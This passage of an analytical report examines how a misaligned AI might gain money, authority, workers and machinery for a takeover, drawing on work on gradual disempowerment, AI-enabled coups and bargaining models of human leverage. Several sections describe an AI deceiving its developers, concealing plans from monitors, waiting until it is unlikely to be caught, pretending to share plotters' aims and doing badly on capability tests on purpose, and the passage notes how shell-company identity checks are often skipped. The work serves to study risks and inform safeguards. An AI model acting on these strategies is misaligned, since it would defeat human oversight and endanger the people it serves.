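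The first AIs to try might be bad at secret projects that last for months or years. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave where people can catch them, which would allow time to prepare. That time could be short. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, reports that METR, in its early-2026 study, expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Carlsmith also suggests that an AI might learn to recognise the risk of getting caught soon after it learns the benefits of power. It would then wait, and people might see few failed attempts before a serious one. We can find out how long AIs remain bad at such projects only by testing successive systems.

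Institutions could also use other AIs to screen requests. A bank's AI might connect thousands of odd requests that no clerk would see together, and Carlsmith expects future defences to include AIs of this kind. But he warns that if making an AI safe also makes it slower or less capable, the defenders may have worse AIs than the ones they are trying to stop. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AIs does not help if the AIs are willing to work together against us.

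He assumes this willingness, which is more plausible for some AIs than for others. If a bank's AI is a copy of the one asking for an account, the two may well have the same goals. If different developers trained them to have different goals, asking the bank's AI for help is risky, just as asking a person would be.

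## The view that people will give the help openly

On the third view, an AI would openly get most of what it needs for a takeover. Firms, governments and ordinary users would hand it money, authority and machinery because it was useful to them, or because their rivals had already done so. For example, an AI that runs a company's purchasing can place orders without a false name or a sympathetic clerk, and suppliers fill them because the company pays its bills.

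### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why this could be hard to reverse. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if AI improved only gradually and no AI plotted against anybody. In their account, governments and markets serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think it may matter more that these institutions have never been able to function without people's work.

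The simplest example Kulveit and colleagues give is a cup of coffee. Someone can buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and the buyer earns a wage too. They estimate that workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most of that money stops going to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

States depend on people in a similar way. They need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states living on oil revenue hardly tax their citizens and so can give them less attention. A government that lived on the profits of AI companies would be in a similar position. Oil does not always make a country undemocratic, as Norway shows, but every oil state has still needed human officials and soldiers.

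Giving people's jobs to AIs is a problem for the view that institutions can refuse an AI, because a gatekeeper is usually an employee. A bank can turn down a strange application if an employee reads it. Once the bank gives that work to an AI, the refusal depends on what the AI does. Workers who are replaced also lose the power to strike against their former employer.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to hand decisions and work to AI. A company that makes a human approve every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and may eventually go out of business. It also has to pay a human worker's minimum wage and social security contributions, while an AI brings few such costs. Governments fear falling behind other governments. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they stop training for it, which makes the AI look even better by comparison.

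People might welcome the early stages of automation. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists' simulations, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over every task. If that is right, workers would benefit from AI during the years when they could still threaten to withhold their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, in which governments tax AI companies and share out the money, would make people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

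The argument relies on the strong assumption that AI progress will continue without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts take this for granted. If progress stalled while states still needed human soldiers, or firms still needed human engineers, those people would keep some leverage.

The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe also need not be an AI takeover, since people could lose their influence to a network of automated firms and ministries with no AI in control of it. But a misaligned AI in that world would find that people had already handed over most of the inputs it needed. It would only have to avoid giving people a reason to ask for those inputs back, and asking would by then be less effective.

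### Coups without accomplices

People have more reason to withhold armed force than any other kind of help, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make their refusal irrelevant. Even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and the broad workforce that keeps the economy going. Any of these people can refuse to help or warn someone. AI systems that could replace all of them would remove that check.

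A hypothetical example shows how much protection the need for human help can provide. Suppose that a coup needs 1,000 soldiers and officials, and that each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.995^1000, which is less than 1 per cent. If 1,000 copies of one AI do the same jobs and all make the same choice, with a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret is 99.5 per cent. This exaggerates the difference, because real copies would see different things and wouldn't all behave the same way. Still, replacing the people with copies of one AI removes most of the opportunities for somebody to object.

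Davidson and colleagues worry mainly that one person or a small group will seize power. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to do so. A president might insist on military robots that put the president's orders above the law. A chief executive might secretly train AIs to be loyal to him or her, and have those AIs build the same loyalty into their successors. A few insiders might keep the best systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or plan a coup. In all these cases the AI does what some human wants, so none of them is an AI takeover.

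Part of the argument also applies to a misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues write that plotters might use an AI that only pretends to share their aims. The coup could succeed until the AI seized power for itself. The plotters would have given it an army and a government without knowing that they were helping it take power. An AI whose misalignment is obvious could not gain power this way, since few people would trust it with a coup.

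The other part that carries over doesn't require a plotter. If a government replaces its soldiers with robots for ordinary military reasons, no soldiers are left to refuse an unlawful order, whether it comes from a general or from the AI that controls the robots. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent providers. That would also help against a misaligned AI, unless the providers' systems cooperated with one another.

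### Work that nobody can check

Lukas Finnveden has sketched how a misaligned AI might benefit from open help inside the company that built it. In his scenario, AIs write all the company's code, train its new models and handle its security. The results look polished, but nobody at the company understands them well enough to know whether the AIs are pursuing a plan of their own. The managers know they can't really trust what they see, yet they let the work continue because they fear losing the race to other companies or countries, much as OpenBrain's committee does in AI 2027.

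In that story, the committee has evidence to argue about, but Finnveden thinks there may be none. Companies can train one AI to monitor another, but the training can only reward it for catching what human judges recognise as an attack. A capable enough AI could do harmful things that people wouldn't recognise even after careful inspection, and training wouldn't reward the monitor for reporting them. If several AIs accused one another of plotting, people might have no way to tell which was right.

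The AIs in this account can use the company's own computers to make themselves more capable. Customers then want the improved systems in their businesses, robots and drones, so the AIs gain physical power without having to forge any documents. Finnveden also expects the conspiracy to be easy to hold together, because almost all of the AIs might be copies of a few models, whereas a human plot on this scale would need thousands of people.

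I find the first half of this more convincing than the second. Companies under pressure often ship work that they don't fully understand. It is less clear that a company would go on for long understanding almost nothing, because it could slow its AIs down enough for people to check them. However, the managers Finnveden describes refuse to accept any delay.

### Signs from 2026

Some people already let an AI spend their money. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells personal agents called Dots that can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that on 2 December the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta has a competing agent, Muse, and according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than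 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half.

These figures show that many people are willing to try such an agent, but not how much they let it buy without asking them first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the scale of "unsupervised AI spending", which would be a better measure of how much users have delegated.

AI companies have gone much further with their own work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, said its AI, Claude, wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September. Finnveden's scenario is more extreme, since people in it no longer understand the code, but the division of labour is similar.

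In November 2026, people at these companies argued in public about how much authority humans should eventually hand to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases, and that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

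Executives at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day Axios published its report. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He accused Axios of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

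Outside observers disagree about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is sensible, and most people who let an AI drive them home don't want it to run the country. But the distinction gives little protection against the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people hand over only tasks. A ministry could hand over its forecasting, then its drafting, then its casework, and find that its remaining officials could no longer do the work without the AI. Amodei accepts part of this. He said companies may need to slow or stop deployment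 where it threatens severe job losses, or where AI helps build the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision.

The disagreement is mostly about AIs that would govern well. The risk of a takeover depends on whether people would give the same authority to an AI that only appeared to share their goals.

Some AI insiders expect to hand over control even though they don't want to. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over humanity permanently. The employee called this "not my preferred outcome" but could see no alternative. That is one anonymous person, but Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share the intuition that a handover is inevitable, and don't necessarily think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent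 Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Ball rejects this "silent consensus" and makes a good empirical point against it. Ball said that if adherents of this view had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and loss of human control than there is. Organisations have evidently been slower to replace people than AI's capabilities would suggest. Ball concedes that this could change if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete companies run by humans.

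### Whether open help can be openly refused

Anyone who wants to stop help that people give openly has the advantage of being able to see it. They don't have to unmask a front person or work out what a parcel is for. A data centre, for example, takes up a lot of land and usually needs permission from a local authority.

American voters recently used that power. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites the broadcaster CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review certain developments more closely.

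The results were less drastic than the score suggests. Bonatesta (2026) breaks them down in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses, so only about half of the 40 measures stopped anyone from building. Nine were non-binding statements of opinion. Most of the rest changed zoning rules, refused to change them, or required a further vote on large projects.

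*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the voters' worries as water, electricity, noise, land and pressure on local utilities. The voters were not trying to prevent an AI takeover, and a developer who dealt with those worries might win the next vote. The measures also did not close any existing data centres. Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 votes, already has more than 200 in operation.

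People can refuse a new data centre in their community and still pay for the services that create demand for it. Many opponents presumably use those services. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) cites an Associated Press survey in which about three in four voters opposed a new data centre in their community. It also cites a forecast by the software company Adobe that AI would send 159 per cent more traffic to American shopping sites on Thanksgiving Day than it had a year earlier.

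Local opposition has stopped some very large projects. In July 2026, the board of Prince William County, Virginia, voted unanimously against a planning change needed for a 785-hectare data centre campus. Two operators had abandoned a comparable project in the same county days earlier, according to ServerNews' *Ещё один ИИ ЦОД, претендовавший на звание самого крупного в мире* (2026). TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026) describes another withdrawal, after residents objected and officials discussed a two-year moratorium. Delays and nervous investors also contributed to that withdrawal.

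But cancelling a project limits an AI's computing power only if it reduces the total that companies build, and the project may reappear in another county. Kump says in a personal newsletter that developers have so far gone wherever "saying no isn't an option". Confirming this would take a study that followed cancelled projects to their next site. Whether refusals reduce the total probably depends on how scarce good sites are. If a company needs ten sites and a hundred counties have suitable ones, ninety can refuse and only delay it. If only twelve counties have enough electricity, three refusals would leave the company one site short.

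Larger jurisdictions are harder to avoid. Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) looks at which states could be next to adopt temporary moratoria, and a state that adopted one would rule out hundreds of towns at once. Developers could still build in other states or abroad. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same thing would happen between countries. If some gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence.

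### Why refusal would have to be collective

Most open help comes in pieces too small to object to. A firm that lets an AI choose its suppliers is making a normal business decision, and so is a competitor that does the same. A laboratory technician can refuse a dangerous order, but when help is given this way, there may be no single request that anyone ought to refuse, even if the requests together give an AI control of an industry.

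It may also be in no firm's interest to be the first to refuse. Suppose ten competing firms can each gain 3 units of profit by letting an AI make their decisions, but each firm that does so costs all ten firms 1 unit each, because people become less able to oversee the industry. A single firm gains 2 by going ahead, whatever the others do. If all ten go ahead, each gains 3 and loses 10, and ends up 7 worse off than if none had. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a manager who fully understood the danger might still let the AI decide. Only a rule that binds all ten firms would change that manager's choice.

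Kulveit and colleagues propose rules of this kind, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing the revenue that AI generates. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it. Davidson and colleagues would add a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They want governments to adopt their safeguards before AI can help with a coup, because a leader who already had that power could remove many of the safeguards.

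A rule that limits a total also needs someone to measure it. No single boat empties the sea, for example, so a government limits the catch of the whole fleet and has to count the fish. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and the role AIs play in courts, policymaking and the security services. They regard the level at which people could no longer recover control as an open research question. The computer scientist Boaz Barak faces a similar difficulty. According to Mowshowitz, Barak's plan for keeping AI under human control would need a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

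## How long AI will depend on human workers

People lose the leverage of withholding their labour once AI is self-sufficient, meaning it could keep making copies of itself even if every human died. In January 2026, Cotra, now at METR, gave a fuller definition that covers the AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots they depend on.

This definition depends on what machines do as well as what they could do. An AI that knows how to run a power station isn't self-sufficient if people still run all the power stations. Cotra expects AIs to be put to work soon after they become capable. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because chipmakers and AI companies would race to automate their own work.

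To keep running, the AIs would first have to maintain their power supply and repair or replace buildings and machines as they wore out. They could at first grow by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build data centers and new power sources. Over longer periods, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

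Each of these stages has its own suppliers. In a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, the moderator, Clara Collier, said it was hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve most of this problem. She compares them to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

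### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better software could make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Collier mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack the sensors to record what human touch detects, so they can't collect the data to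 train a robot. Others reply that different sensors might make up for this, as laser and radar sensors help a self-driving car whose cameras are worse than human eyes.

Durability matters to Lee as much as dexterity. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. He accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

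Lee also expects manufacturing to be slow. Even with a working prototype, he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to a billion affordable robots needed to replace people. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots carry lunches along pavements. They seemed to work well when Lee saw them six years before the debate, and the company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee said costs fall predictably once production is growing, but this wouldn't help a robot whose elbow motor wore out every week.

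They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will want to train AIs on this knowledge because chip production is already struggling to keep up with demand, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn much of it by reading and by trial and error. Training AIs on the knowledge would be harder if specialists didn't cooperate, since somebody has to record what they do. An AI could still relearn much of it if they all refused, although it might ruin a lot of chips while it learned.

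An AI might also bypass robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He points out that we can build aeroplanes but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. Cotra's route would still need people or robots for the initial laboratory work, as Yudkowsky's protein story does, but far fewer people would have a chance to refuse.

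### What humanoid robots do now

Lee said that a rapid increase in humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That increase may have started. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts first-half shipments at more than 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's third-quarter count as more than 16,000, for a nine-month total of over 38,000.

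IDC, another market research firm, estimated close to 25,000 for the first half (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). So the figure for the first half is uncertain by nearly a factor of two.

In April, IDC (2026) forecast that annual robot shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030, and by October it expected more than 750,000. If makers ship 50,000 this year, as Counterpoint Research projects, the newer forecast requires output to almost double every year until 2030. If output doubled every year for eleven years, it would reach about 100 million robots a year in 2037. That is much closer to Cotra's timeline than to Lee's, but few products double their sales eleven times in a row, and the robots would also have to be able to do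 the work.

At present, most of these robots don't do much work. IDC estimates that about 70 per cent of those shipped in the first half went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. About 30 per cent went into real-world work, up from 16 per cent in 2025. Counterpoint puts manufacturing at 13 per cent and warehousing and logistics at 5 per cent, or roughly 4,000 machines combined.

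BMW's trial of humanoid robots in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is one of the best documented. According to BMW Group, Figure 02 robots picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. They moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or a little over one a minute. In a Georgia warehouse, another humanoid, Digit, has moved more than 100,000 storage containers. Sellers points out that each of these deployments covers a single task in a controlled area, and that 100,000 containers is a small number for a large distribution centre.

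The robots' speed varies a lot by task. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) describes a garment robot made by the Chinese company Aitu that took ten seconds to move a piece of cloth to a table. Aitu's chief executive said it worked at 20 to 30 per cent of a person's pace. The manufacturer UBTech said in January that its latest model was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. But Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a different firm's robot that cut threads into holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with a worker's 18. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids can perform individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

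Tesla's experience gives some support to both Lee and Cotra. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that the Optimus robot's hands break, which is the kind of problem Lee expects, and that its AI can't cope with unfamiliar situations, which fits Cotra's diagnosis. A month later, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, aimed to deliver the first robots to customers in late 2027 and named hands, durability and AI as the remaining problems (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Musk also said it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That rate, about a million a year, is more than IDC expects from the entire industry in 2030.

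Humanoid robots are only part of automation, because simpler machines are often cheaper and tougher. Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or fixing it when it breaks. Such a factory could produce far more with the same staff, but it would still stop without them.

### How many people would be enough

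An AI could become much less dependent on people before it became self-sufficient. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work for an AI population. The AIs see what the workers see and tell them what to do. The AIs would still need people for physical labor, but they would no longer need the expertise of someone like a chip engineer.

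Lee thinks AI could reach a version of this milestone a decade or more before it becomes fully self-sufficient, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra imagines millions of robots with only thousands of humans filling the gaps, which Lee doesn't find plausible. He thinks the number of humans would be in the tens of millions, though he admits he doesn't know the exact figure. People would still have to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables and do the 1 per cent of a mining job that a robot couldn't. He argues that these jobs are scattered, so if the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, it would need a person at that mine.

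What refusal can achieve depends largely on how many people an AI needs. An AI that needed 5,000 people and paid them $100,000 a year each would spend $500 million a year on wages, which is about the scale of income METR imagined for AIs running email scams. Thirty million people at $30,000 each would cost $900 billion a year. They would also need food, housing, medical care and somewhere to spend their wages, which other people would have to provide.

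An AI that needed only a small workforce could easily find enough willing helpers. The world has about five billion people of working age. If 999 in a thousand refused to help, the remaining five million would be more than enough to fill 5,000 jobs but too few to fill 30 million. A small workforce would also be easier to coerce. A small armed force could hold a few thousand people in one place, but controlling tens of millions across several continents would require police, administrators and transport workers, who could also refuse. This is why Cotra says that once the number of workers needed falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious concern.

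Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, but needing that many people doesn't guarantee that any of them will refuse to help. Nearly all of them do this work as an ordinary job, and an AI that controlled a government could keep them at work and let the existing economy provide for them. To stop it, they would have to find out whom they were working for and then strike together.

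Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people at each stage, and track how the total falls. Without that count, she and Lee are relying mostly on intuition.

### Needing people to win and needing them afterwards

An AI might need human help to take over, and then to keep its power stations and chip plants running. The number of people it needs can differ greatly between these two stages. An AI that could seize a country's automated weapons might win with a few accomplices, then depend on tens of millions of workers for years. In AI 2027, by contrast, the AI needs an enormous workforce to build its robots and no workers after that.

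RAND's requirement that an AI survive without human maintenance applies only after a takeover. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Even if Lee is right that AI will depend on human workers for fifty years, that is a reason to expect some people to survive a takeover, not to expect a takeover to be fifty years away.

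In Carlsmith's framework, an AI's dependence on people can deter it in two ways. Needing their help to take over lowers its chance of success, and needing them afterwards lowers the value of success if it expects them to stop working or work badly. The second deterrent is probably weaker, because a laboratory that turns down a suspicious order risks losing a customer, while a worker who defies an AI that already controls the police risks much more.

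Human workers may also help build the machines that replace them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Cotra predicted that AIs will probably outperform the best human experts at every kind of remote work in the early 2030s. Such AIs could use human workers to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two those robots could run chip factories and gather raw materials. If that is right, refusing to build the robots would give people far more bargaining power than refusing to maintain data centres once the robots exist. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, suggested that humanity might delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this bargaining power, but warned that doing so could create conflict with AIs that wanted to survive.

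### What happens to human leverage as AI improves

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues against the common hope that humans and AI will go on needing each other and that this will keep the relationship good for both. He uses a model from bargaining theory to argue that this hope fails as AI becomes more capable, unless the AI cares about people. Mutualism is the biological term for a relationship that benefits both partners.

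In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Let θ be the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human cooperation. If it takes everything and people stop cooperating, it produces θ of its full output. If it gives people a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x. An AI with no concern for people therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ. Let h be the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal that improves on going it alone for both sides can exist only if

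h < 1 − θ

If people need a fifth of the resources, an AI that is 50 per cent independent would give up as much as half to keep them working, so a deal that suits both is possible. An AI that is 95 per cent independent would give up no more than a twentieth, which is less than people need. The AI's capability does not appear in the inequality, because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. People lose this leverage when the AI gets better at working without them, however capable it is in other ways.

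People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. Let γ be that damage as a fraction of the AI's full output. The AI may then accept a deal that leaves people better off than before if

h < 1 − θ + γ

Damage of 20 units is a fifth of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only a fiftieth of the output of one that can produce 1,000. With θ at 95 per cent, the first AI would concede up to 25 per cent of the resources and the second only 7 per cent. So a threat that protects people from a moderately capable AI may give them very little protection from a much stronger one, unless the damage people can do grows as fast as the AI's output.

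An AI that depends completely on people may still treat them badly. If it is a much stronger bargainer, it will pay them only enough to keep them working, which may leave them worse off than before AI. The workers with earpieces could easily end up in this position. Mohseni also shows that when several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until none has any leverage. Tens of millions of replaceable workers would therefore need something like a union to gain leverage. A few hundred irreplaceable chip engineers might have power without one until the AI learned their jobs.

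The argument's most important premise is that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it from the model. AI might keep depending on people if new tasks for them keep appearing. An AI with no use for people's land, energy or materials might also leave them alone. But if people lose their leverage, the model implies that only an AI that cares about them would leave them better off than before.

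Mohseni adds that developers and users would have to keep penalising AIs that didn't care about people, because an AI that gives people nothing has more resources to spread. If caring AIs give people 20 per cent of their resources and monitors catch half of the uncaring ones, each AI caught must lose at least 40 per cent of its resources to remove this advantage. This result assumes that AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep.

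In response to the hope that institutions will protect humans whatever the AI wants, Mohseni argues that if AI remains a tool, people will depend on the goodwill of whoever controls it. If AIs have goals of their own, laws and property rights might help by making it costly to mistreat people, but only while that cost is large compared with what the AI can produce. Somebody also has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If another AI enforces it, people depend on that AI's goals, and if the law is built into the AI itself, it is a form of alignment.

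This is a good argument against expecting laws to restrain an AI that has already become independent. It is less decisive about the years before that, when institutions could affect how quickly the AI becomes independent, for example by keeping people in essential jobs at chip plants and power stations. Mohseni recommends using that time to build ways of holding AIs to their promises, since an AI that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms.

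Mohseni also advises governments to monitor both how much AI depends on people and how capable it is. A rule that halted development at a certain level of capability would give every capable AI a reason to do badly on tests. An AI would probably find it harder to hide that a chip plant had stopped employing people.

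## Whether identity checks can keep an AI from money and companies

An AI that still depended on human workers would have to pay them, and to do so on any scale it would need a bank account, or a company that could hold one. An AI can't get either in its own name because the law doesn't treat it as a person. It would have to use a false identity or find a human to apply. The main obstacle to both is a set of rules that governments wrote to keep criminals and terrorists out of the financial system.

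### What banks and company sellers must check

A bank's know-your-customer checks are part of its anti-money-laundering obligations. When the customer is a company, the bank has to identify the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls it. This may not be the director who signs the form. The bank must then monitor the account and report anything suspicious to the authorities.

*Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) traces these duties of American banks to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress made customer checks compulsory after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a 2016 regulation required banks to identify the owners behind many corporate accounts.

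The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standard, also expects a "risk-based approach". A consultancy from New Zealand might only need to supply the usual documents, while a company from a country with a reputation for corruption should face harder questions.

Company-formation agents file the paperwork that creates a company. Many of the companies they sell are shell companies, which have no real business but can own property, sign contracts and hold bank accounts. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. FATF's rules require that the authorities be able to find out who owns any shell company. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, argues that in practice this depends on the agent, because police powers stop at the border and company registries mostly just file what they receive. Yet many countries, including the United States at the time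 of the study, did not license these agents.

### An experiment with company sellers

The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the agents followed the rules. They posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what it would cost to set up a company and what identification the agent would need. They assigned different versions of the email at random. The comparison group heard from consultants in rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway. Other agents heard from consultants who showed obvious signs of corruption or terrorist financing, or who offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

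Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for none. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives the full breakdown. About a quarter of the replies asked for a certified identity document, as the rules require, and another quarter asked for something weaker. Slightly more than a quarter refused the business.

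The table shows what share of all the emails led to each outcome, leaving out most American agents, whom the researchers analysed separately.

| Customer | Certified document | Weaker identification | No identification | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (comparison) | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Signs of corruption | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
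| Offer of extra payment | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

Agents were more careful when a customer showed signs of terrorism, though one in twenty still offered such a customer a company without asking for identification. Signs of corruption made almost no difference. Fewer agents asked corrupt-looking customers for certified documents, which troubles Findley and colleagues, but this is mainly because fewer agents replied to those customers. About a third of the agents who replied asked for certified documents, whether or not the customer looked corrupt.

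The offer of extra money had a more limited effect than Findley and colleagues suggest when they conclude that a significant proportion of agents "can be bribed". Agents who received the offer were less likely to ask for certified documents, even among those who replied. But they were no more likely to waive identification altogether, and the table shows them slightly less likely to do so. The money seems to have persuaded some agents to accept weaker documents.

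Findley and colleagues also calculated that a customer in the international sample would have to approach about 12 agents, on average, before one offered a company without any identification. The average was 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries, even though rich countries wrote most of the rules. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in tax havens or developing countries. Compliance was especially poor in the United States, where 41.5 per cent of the agents who replied wanted no documents.

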